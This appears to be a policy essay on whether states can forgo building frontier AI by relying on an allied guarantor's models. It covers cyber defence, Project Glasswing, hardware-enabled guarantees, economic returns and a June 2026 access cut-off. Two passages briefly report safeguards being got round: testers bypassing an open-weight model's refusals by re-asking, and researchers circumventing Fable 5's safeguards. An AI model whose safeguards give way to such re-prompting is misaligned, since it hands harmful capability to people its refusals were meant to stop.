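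The larger claims are about how AI could change military research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. America plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and are valuable because they are hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of them made its first patrol, the science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. If something like this happened, the American nuclear umbrella would depend on keeping up in AI.

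Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take this reasoning furthest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten all its rivals, because it might dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It also proposes a nonproliferation policy of tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

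Mutual Assured AI Malfunction resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe attacks on an AI programme before it is finished, which is closer to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. For the threat to be stable, rivals would have to agree on when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance, and there is no obvious sign of this, such as a nuclear test.

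The strategy also gives little support to a bargain with allies. Its nonproliferation measures target rogue actors more than friendly governments that build AI. A state that couldn't sabotage a superpower's data centres itself would need a protector to do so, whether or not it had given up its own models.

The argument for relying on an ally requires only that frontier AI give a state useful military and cyber power, and the tests leave little doubt that it does. Nothing models have done so far shows that frontier AI is decisive in war, but tanks aren't decisive either, and an ally's tanks can still replace some of a state's own.

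### Whether AI is a weapon at all

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is closer to the internal combustion engine or electricity than to a weapon. Engines improved nearly every weapon of the twentieth century and also drove tractors and delivery vans. Kunertova, citing Horowitz, calls AI a general-purpose military technology that will be part of almost every digital system NATO uses.

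This objection only slightly weakens the claim that an ally can supply the military benefits. A guarantor whose army has trucks can reach the front faster, and its ally gains from that without owning any trucks. Similarly, an ally benefits if AI helps American commanders plan that ally's defence. Horowitz's comparison does much more to weaken the premise that most of AI's value is military, because no government would give up engines in return for a defence treaty.

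A supporter of the weapon analogy could reply that nuclear physics was general-purpose too. Governments still separated reactors from bombs, at least well enough for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to allow one and forbid the other. A state might likewise give up AI built for attack and keep the rest. Developers have already begun to sell specialised models. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes one that OpenAI trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes.

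Inspectors can measure the difference between uranium for a power station and uranium for a bomb, but a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief get in, depending on who is asking and why. When Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview in June 2026, it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release a model of that kind to everyone. Its partners were using the model to write patches and check new software before release, so removing the model's ability to attack would also have removed much of its value for defence.

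Safeguards are weaker still on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task during testing, and that the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

The premise that AI is worth having mainly for its military power therefore fails for general-purpose models, even leaving aside their economic value. It might hold for narrower models, such as those a government trains on secret military data or builds only to attack foreign networks. An ally could reasonably ask a state to do without those models.

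### Threatening retaliation

An ally could use frontier AI on a state's behalf by threatening to retaliate against an attacker, defending the state's networks, or giving the state tools to defend them itself.

Retaliation is closest to what guarantors already do. NATO has recognised since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, and the United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that one could count as an armed attack under their treaty. Kunertova finds that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that the use of AI makes little difference in itself. An existing guarantee should therefore cover an AI-enabled attack that kills hundreds of people or shuts down a country's power supply. The guarantor can respond with missiles, sanctions or anything else that would hurt the attacker enough, so it doesn't have to use AI.

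Most cyberattacks are much smaller than that. In July 2022 hackers working for Iran took down many of Albania's online government services. Albania is a NATO member, and its prime minister, Edi Rama, considered invoking the alliance's collective defence clause but decided not to. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Meanwhile, the attackers struck again and disrupted the system that Albanian police use at the border.

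A little arithmetic shows why deterrence is weak at this level. Suppose an attack is worth *v* to the attacker and costs *c* to carry out. The victim has a probability *t* of tracing it, the guarantor then retaliates with probability *r*, and retaliation does harm *h*. The threat deters the attacker only if

t × r × h > v − c

For an invasion, *t* is 1 because everyone can see who is invading. If the invader hopes to gain 20 and retaliation would do harm of 400, *r* has to exceed only 0.05 to deter the invasion. For a cyberattack where *v* is 5, *c* is 4, *t* is 0.5 and *h* is 20, *r* has to exceed 0.1. If AI cuts the cost of the attack from 4 to 1, *r* has to exceed 0.4. The guarantor would then have to retaliate four times as often to deter the same attack, and Albania's experience suggests that allies are reluctant to retaliate at all.

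NATO could help by deciding in advance what would trigger a response, as Kunertova recommends, although an attacker who knows exactly where the threshold lies can stay just below it. NATO could also treat a series of small attacks as one large one, which makes repeated attacks riskier for a hostile government. In 2021 its members agreed that the cumulative effect of cyberattacks might amount to an armed attack.

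Retaliation is even less useful against criminals, because a guarantor can't threaten an anonymous gang the way it can threaten a government with cities and an army to lose. Advanced hacking skills also spread within months, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. One attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get nearly as far.

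AISI's open-weight results predate any test of whether open models could match the jump Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If the best attacks require the latest closed models, the analogy is stronger, because only a few governments will be able to carry them out at first, and governments are easier to deter. The protected state would still be exposed to everyone else a few months later.

### Defending an ally's networks

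A guarantor can do much defensive work without entering its ally's territory or networks. Hospitals in Lisbon and Seoul use many of the same operating systems and browsers as hospitals in Chicago. When an American company uses AI to find and fix a flaw in that software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no American guarantee. This is one of the few ways AI can protect an ally at almost no extra cost to the guarantor.

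An update protects only the organisations that install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the slow part of software security used to be finding flaws, and is now checking them, reporting them and getting fixes into use. Updates also don't protect an organisation that has left a password where attackers can find it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these models used basic means such as exposed passwords and other credentials.

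This kind of defence requires knowing which machines a hospital runs, which of them it can safely restart and who should have access. The same article describes a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a server, it doesn't matter much to the attacker, but a defender's agent that makes the same mistake might shut down an intensive care unit.

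Guarantors do sometimes send people to help: since 2018, US Cyber Command has sent teams to more than twenty countries, at their governments' invitation, to search for intruders in their networks. One went to Albania after the 2022 attack. These visits help remove an intruder who has been in a network for months. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a team flying in from another continent might arrive after the attacker had control. Protected states keep some conventional forces to hold out until help arrives, but against attacks this fast they would need most of their cyber defences in place beforehand.

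American companies could remotely run defensive agents inside a foreign ministry or a power company all day, and security companies already monitor customers' networks from a distance. To work well, the agents would need broad access to the system and permission to shut parts of it down. A government might give a foreign contractor that much control over a ministry's email but hesitate to do the same for its intelligence service. In the terms used earlier, the ally could supply more security, but the autonomy cost *k* would rise steeply.

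### Project Glasswing: handing over the tools

The clearest example of the third approach is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave early access to about 50 organisations, mainly American technology companies and banks, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks, they had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

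Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is mostly good news for an ally, because it means more than one company can supply the tools. The ally also has reason to hurry, because the head start is short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other developers will have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

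In June 2026 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separately obtained access to the newer Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

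Membership follows friendship with the United States more closely than it follows treaties. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, but also India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and Switzerland, which is neutral. A private company runs the programme and chooses its members, so a government can't claim a place under an alliance treaty. Chatham House warns that even close alignment with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

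Glasswing had invited only about 200 organisations by June, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. A town's water company probably won't be among the first few hundred. It would benefit when a partner fixed software it used, but it would have to use weaker models to find its own misconfigured machines.

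Of the three services, handing over tools suits cyber defence best, because the people who know a network can use the model on it every day. But the protected state has to use the ally's AI itself, so the bargain must let it use frontier models, even if it has agreed to stop building and owning them. A state that had agreed to stop using them would have to rely on retaliation and on fixes to shared software, which would leave it badly exposed to ordinary attacks.

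So an ally can use frontier AI on a state's behalf to deter a major attack or to repair software that everyone uses. It can also help with the daily defence of the state's own networks, but somebody inside the state has to do much of that work.

### When the guarantor's own AI is a threat

A state that relies on another country's AI for protection also has to consider what that country could do to it. Reports in 2013 that the United States had monitored Angela Merkel's phone caused a serious dispute between two close allies. A guarantor whose AI agents ran inside German ministries would have far better opportunities to spy. It could also demand concessions by threatening to withdraw AI systems, and it would know which ones its ally needed most.

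A large lead in AI might also make the guarantor less interested in the alliance. Great powers have often protected smaller states in return for bases and influence. If AI-guided long-range weapons and better surveillance made those bases less useful, the guarantor would have less to lose by leaving. Its reliability (*r*) would then fall even though the force it could send (*g*) had grown.

Allies have lived with this kind of imbalance for decades. The United States could have destroyed any of its allies with nuclear weapons, and few of them planned for that possibility. But AI gives a state more reason to worry about an ally that would never attack it, because AI is useful for spying on a friend or winning a trade dispute, and nuclear weapons are a poor tool for both.

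Some researchers have looked for ways a leading state could reassure others. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie consider AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders how the owner is using the chips, or block uses that an agreement forbids. They distinguish two kinds of promise such chips might support.

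A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state move ahead as long as its AI did not threaten other countries. The version most relevant to a state without nuclear weapons is a promise not to deploy powerful new offensive capabilities. The leading state might, for example, train its autonomous drones to refuse to take part in attacks and let others verify this. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of their most speculative ideas, partly because defence is hard to define. A strike on missile launchers inside an enemy's territory could be either defensive or offensive. The promise also creates a problem for the leading state's allies, because a state that can't strike an aggressor's territory is less able to retaliate for an attack on them. The leading state would have to keep enough other weapons to make its threats believable.

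A balance of power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power each uses for training, give one another a veto over new training runs, or share access to the leading models. Caps would be fairly easy to verify, but a state with better algorithms or more research assistants could still pull ahead. Caps would also be a large sacrifice for the leader, which would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee if other states would believe it.

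All of this depends on chips that no party can secretly alter. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised *n* devices and inspectors tested a random share *p*, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each altered chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 is about 63%. Those are reasonable odds against a secret data centre, which would need many altered chips. But a thief might need only one to steal a powerful model, and that one would probably go unnoticed. The proposal therefore adds other protections, including supervised factories and searches by national intelligence agencies.

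Sharing models would do the most for a protected state. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to send a model to another state's secure chips. The recipient could run the model privately, and the sender could never take it back, but the recipient could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A protected state would then no longer have to trust its guarantor to keep that model available, though it would still depend on the guarantor for the next one.

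## The case that frontier AI is like productive capacity

Military planning and hacking are a small part of what people do with AI. Companies also use it to write software and design products, and an ally's promise to fight doesn't give them AI for those tasks.

The argument against relying on an ally is that frontier AI raises output and speeds up research across the economy, and part of the gain goes only to the countries that build the models. Because states turn wealth and know-how into military power, a country that gave up building would become poorer now and weaker later, and an ally's promise of defence would not make it richer. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that some of the gain goes only to builders. If a country can get nearly all the benefit by using AI that others build, it could give up building and lose very little.

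### What electricity did for armies and factories

A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses across many industries, and delivers its full benefits only after people change other things to suit it. Ding and Dafoe (2021) take this definition from economists in *Engines of Power*. They say the screw doesn't qualify, because nearly every industry uses screws but only to fasten things. Electricity easily qualifies. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI fits a very similar definition.

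As Ding and Dafoe describe, electricity brought armies and navies many improvements rather than the war-winning weapon many people had expected. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, had imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. The improvements included searchlights that guarded harbours at night and the telegraph, which helped Prussia mobilise quickly in 1870. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from one central position. British radio intelligence then contributed greatly to defeating German submarines.

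Electricity also increased what factories could make for a war. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity was not the only cause, since the British government was also spending heavily on aircraft, and economists disagree about how much electrification raised productivity. But there is good evidence for the wider link between productivity and military strength. Ding and Dafoe cite Beckley's finding that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively across hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987.

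All this took decades. Factories had their first practical dynamos in the 1870s, but manufacturing productivity did not feel the full effect until the 1920s. Radar, which was important in the Second World War, used a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had discovered in 1888. If AI followed the same timetable as electricity, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects could take until about the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe made that estimate before ChatGPT existed, though they allowed that technologies may now spread faster. AI's hacking ability has arrived much sooner than their estimate.

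They argue that armed forces gain more from a general-purpose technology if their country's civilian industry is strong in it. Their most relevant evidence comes from Russia, whose military tried hard to electrify by itself. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

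Poor communications hurt the Russian army at Tannenberg in August 1914. One of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans, who intercepted detailed Russian marching orders, took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's general backwardness does not fully explain its weakness in communications, because it kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia's ally Britain had one of the best military communications systems in the world, but this did not help, because British experts could not run the Russian army's telephones from London.

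One case can't prove a general rule, and Russia's weakness was a lack of electricians, engineers and manufacturers rather than of the world's best inventors. Ding and Dafoe likewise argue that, for AI, a broad pool of engineers who can adapt models to military tasks matters more than star researchers or the most advanced technology. A country could keep such a pool without building frontier models. So Russia's experience is strong evidence against giving up the use of AI, but much weaker evidence against giving up building it.

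### When a technology is strategic

Ding and Dafoe also asked what makes a technology worth a government's attention. Their answer, in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), is a rough formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is an effect on other people that a decision-maker, such as a company, has no reason to take into account. Nationalization here means how much the effect helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Because the formula multiplies the three, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Basic medical research, for example, is important and has large externalities, but it scores low on nationalization because rivals can read the results.

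In the 1980s, when the United States feared losing its technological lead to Japan, officials mistakenly treated whole industries as strategic because they were "high-tech", a category so broad that it included makers of scales and cash registers. America had a high-tech trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 when counted by industry, but a surplus of $3.5 billion when counted by product. AI is clearly important, but that alone doesn't show that a state needs its own.

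Ding and Dafoe identify three kinds of externality, and an ally's promise bears differently on each. Infrastructure externalities arise when an asset benefits the whole economy and its owner can't charge for all of the benefit. Their example is railways, and they think this kind of externality is the most important consideration for AI. But most of these benefits come from using the asset. Germany's first steam railway, which opened in 1835, benefited passengers between Nuremberg and Fürth even though its locomotive came from Newcastle.

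Cumulative externalities arise when an early lead makes later success easier, through experience, scale or a base of loyal customers. Aircraft engines are so hard to learn to make that China's companies still trailed the leaders in 2021 despite government support. In AI, a company with more users can collect more data, improve its models and attract still more users. These advantages go to those who build the technology, and Ding and Dafoe expect them to be smaller where armed forces can draw on open civilian research, as in image recognition, and larger for complex autonomous weapons.

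Dependency externalities arise when someone can cut off the supply of an asset that has few substitutes. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. Germany could keep fighting partly because its chemists had already learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air. Chips are the obvious equivalent in AI. An ally could promise to supply them, so this is the one problem a treaty could address directly.

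Using a dependency against a rival also has a drawback. American companies had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Refusing to sell this equipment to China gives the United States leverage, but it also sends customers to European and Japanese companies, which gain experience and income from the larger market.

A state that only uses AI can therefore get most of the infrastructure benefits, and an ally can reduce that state's dependence. The case for building frontier models rests mainly on the cumulative advantages.

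### What AI has added to output so far

So far, the AI boom has shown up in the American economy mostly as spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated its effects with the Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices, which make households wealthier and more willing to spend, brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

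Those figures cover the effect of building data centres, not of using them. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he put AI's total contribution since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point.

Many more US businesses use AI than a few years ago. The Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they have used it in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share on this new measure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is higher among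 large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Profits have not risen as widely as productivity. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

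The pattern is not limited to one country. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These averages combine all four countries, so they can't show whether American firms gained more from having the leading developers at home, but with so few firms reporting any effect, the difference can't have been large.

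One explanation is that experiments usually measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the company 10% more productive if the code waits a week for someone to approve it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that the trends had changed little over time. It adds that gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment.

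Some economists think AI has begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports one Stanford economist's view that American firms are starting to benefit from years of reorganisation. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this, finding that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting either for working hours or for how fully firms were using their existing capacity. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. The evidence currently favours the sceptics.

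AI has made a clearer difference to research. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000. They also cite AlphaFold, which is widely used in protein research, and coding tools that speed up AI research itself.

These achievements differ in how much they help the country that built the AI. Anyone can read a published proof, so the Navier-Stokes result scores low on nationalization in Ding and Dafoe's formula. But a company that finds a better way of training models can keep it secret and use it to build its next model.

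### What builders gain that users don't

A country that uses AI gains when its workers produce more, and one that builds it can also gain profits, tax revenue, skills and control over later models.

Investors evidently expect large profits from AI. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Foreigners can buy these shares, so a country can share in the profits without having an AI company of its own.

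Builders also take the financial risk. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of about 3.6% of American GDP a year. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity might have to nearly triple to justify the spending. If it doesn't, investors will have subsidized users' AI. Even successful inventors usually keep little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of technological advances since 1948, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers.

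A medium-sized country might not want to build its own frontier models. Suppose AI adds 50 a year to the output of a country with an income of 1,000, and the country pays foreign companies 10 a year to use their models, for a net gain of 40. If it instead spent 30 a year building equally good models, it would be 20 worse off, unless it could sell them abroad. On these numbers, a guarantor could get the country to forgo building models without paying it, but would have to pay it 40 a year to stop using AI.

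The price is the uncertain part. If one foreign company had no serious competitors, it could charge almost 50 and leave the country with hardly any gain. Competition between developers, including those that publish their weights, keeps the price down. A state that doesn't build its own frontier AI relies on this competition lasting.

Taxes make the comparison less favourable to users. Leicht and Dean Ball warn in *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that AI could move income from workers to owners of capital, and from other countries to those where companies build the AI. If an American system replaces accountants in Lyon, France loses the income tax they paid, and much of the profit may go to a company that pays its taxes elsewhere. French firms and their customers would still gain from cheaper accounting, but the French government could have less to spend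 on pensions or an army even if the country as a whole were richer.

The value of skills is harder to estimate. People who have trained a frontier model know things about training that they can't learn from using one, and they can train the next model. But many of the skills that raise a country's income come from education and from using the technology. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States gained more from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities were quicker to teach the new skills.

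Control over later models could matter more than any of these. The builder decides what a model will refuse to do, which languages and industries it serves best, and who gets the next version first. A user can complain or change supplier, which is usually enough for a hospital's appointment system but may not be for a model that designs a country's weapons or runs much of its civil service.

A country can get some of these benefits without building models. Soto and colleagues report that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. AI developers need huge amounts of it. The memory industry gives South Korea profits, skilled jobs and something to bargain with. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht warned that countries without frontier AI could face a gradual but irreversible decline, and suggested that they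 look for things that will stay scarce when intelligence is abundant.

### Computing power as a national resource

Owning a model is of limited use without the computing power to run it. Pruet and colleagues ask whether computing power could become a decisive national resource, as oil was in the twentieth century. Put simply, they ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and they don't claim to know the answer.

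There are reasons to think frontier AI is like productive capacity. Newer models solve harder problems when they have more computing power to reason with, so a country with more chips can get more and better answers from the same model. Models also tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, the country that first reaches one important level of ability will probably be first to reach others.

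Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring a country's position by how much AI output of a given quality its data centres can sustain, and by how long its government would take to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country that had the chips could do well on both measures with foreign models. An agreement that barred it from training frontier models might then weaken its position much less than one that limited its chips.

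They also warn of the opposite mistake. A country that spends heavily on computing power and turns out to be wrong about AI will have less to spend on everything else, and will fall behind rivals that invested more wisely. Most potential US allies would take this risk when they are already far behind, because they have so little of the world's AI computing power.

### Ordinary technology or automated research

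Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. They expect companies to need decades to change how they work, and to move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI will automatically speed up science. In a passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, they warn that if AI makes good predictions from wrong theories, researchers may hold on to those theories for longer.

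If they are right, a country that uses other countries' models can do as well as one that builds its own. Three-quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the two weeks before the Census Bureau's October survey, so a country that bought American models and taught its firms to use them well could come to benefit more from AI than the United States. Leicht and Ball therefore think middle powers should concentrate on adoption, where they can still win.

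Other forecasters expect AI to take over AI research itself, with each generation of models helping to build the next one faster. *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) both explore how even a small lead could then become decisive. The flat profit figures are weak evidence against this, because it could happen inside a few companies before most businesses had adopted AI. The results in mathematics and the use of AI in AI research are stronger evidence for it, though neither shows that progress will keep accelerating.

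The speed of growth determines how much a delay costs. Suppose two countries get the same benefits from AI, but one gets them *L* years later. If AI raises output by a proportion *g* each year, the follower's output is below the leader's by

1 − 1 / (1 + g)ᴸ

Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%, so AI might add one percentage point a year. He contrasts this with the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Pruet and colleagues cite a still faster scenario modelled by Epoch AI, in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, growth of about 26% a year. The scenario assumes that training AI able to do any human work would take only 2,500 times more computing power than training the largest models so far.

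| Growth from AI | Six months behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.5% poorer | 2% poorer |
| 10% a year | 5% poorer | 17% poorer |
| 26% a year | 11% poorer | 37% poorer |

In the slow case, even a two-year delay costs a country less than many governments spend on defence, but in the fast case it costs more than most recessions do.

While developers sell their best models to everyone, a country that buys access need not be behind. But faster AI progress gives developers more reason to keep their best models for their own research, and governments more reason to keep them at home. The delay before other countries get access could therefore lengthen just as each month of it set those countries further back. If that happened, the follower's loss of income would also become a loss of military power within a few years, much faster than electricity changed the balance between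 Britain and Russia.

It also matters how hard it is to catch up. According to *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, followers might copy breakthroughs cheaply, for example by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, or the frontier might stay out of their reach. A state that stops building could start again later if copying remains easy, but its decision might be permanent if copying becomes hard.

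No government can be sure which forecast is right, and the fast one matters even to governments that think it unlikely. Suppose a state expects to be two years behind if it gives up building frontier AI, and thinks there is a 10% chance of growth at 26% a year and a 90% chance of growth at 1%. The fast case adds about 3.7% of output to its expected loss, and the slow case adds about 1.8%. About two-thirds of the expected loss therefore comes from the fast case, even though the state considers it improbable. Its ally would also find it hardest to make up the difference in that case.

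## Using an ally's AI instead of building one's own

A guarantor that wants an ally to stop building frontier AI can offer to let the ally use the guarantor's models, as well as defend it. The ally would then keep most of what AI adds to its income and lose mainly the profits, skills and control that come from building AI.

### What access does to the price

In the earlier example, the guarantor had to pay the state at least T = 5 a year to give up a productive asset that earned y = 6. Suppose the guarantor now also lets the state use its AI for a yearly fee *f*. While access works, the state earns a share *a* of the income that its own asset would have earned. Let *q* be the reliability of access, meaning the share of that benefit the state can count on. The state expects to gain aqy and pays f, so the smallest payment it should accept becomes

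T = (1 − aq)y + f − p + s − rg + k

With the earlier numbers (p = 3, s = rg = 4 and k = 2), a = 0.9 and f = 1, the terms after the first add up to zero, so the payment T is 6 − 5.4q. It falls from 5 to about 1.1 if q = 0.9, and to 3.3 if q = 0.5. If access never worked (q = 0), it would rise to 6, because the state would be paying the fee for nothing.

Access also gives the guarantor more leverage. Without access, even complete protection (all 8 units of security the state needs) was not enough to make the state give up the asset for free. With q = 0.9, T is 5.14 − rg, so the state would agree without payment once it could count on a little over 5 units of security from its ally instead of 4.

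Sharing the asset equally reduced T to 1.5 in the earlier example. The guarantor gives up less by granting access than by giving a half share if q is above about 0.83, and more if q is lower.

These numbers understate the cost of the state's own asset, because frontier AI is very expensive to build. If running the asset cost 5 a year instead of 3, T would be −0.9 at q = 0.9, and the state would give it up willingly. Many middle powers are probably in this position. A guarantor would gain little by asking them to forgo something they wouldn't have built.

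The formula also treats q and r as separate, though both depend on the same government. A quarrel serious enough to end access would probably weaken the promise of defence too, so the state could lose both at once.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its scheme for sharing models that find software flaws, to European organisations, including NATO, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*. The same day, the White House issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders can't check how the government applies it.

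A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the US Treasury secretary, according to Rasser.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

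The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if the report is right, allies lost access because of an ability that their enemies could easily get elsewhere.

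The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that several delegations at the G7 summit in Evian, France, raised the idea of access for "trusted partners" with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner. RUSI found that the summit produced nothing conclusive.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The US government approved more than 100 of them on 26 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos 5, including for Glasswing's foreign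 partners.

In his interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, Leicht called the shutdown a "red herring" for allies, because American users had lost Fable 5 too. That is fair about the shutdown, but it doesn't fit how Mythos 5 came back. Reed also cited a report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials suspected of ties to China. If so, Anthropic's choice of foreign partners was one cause of the order.

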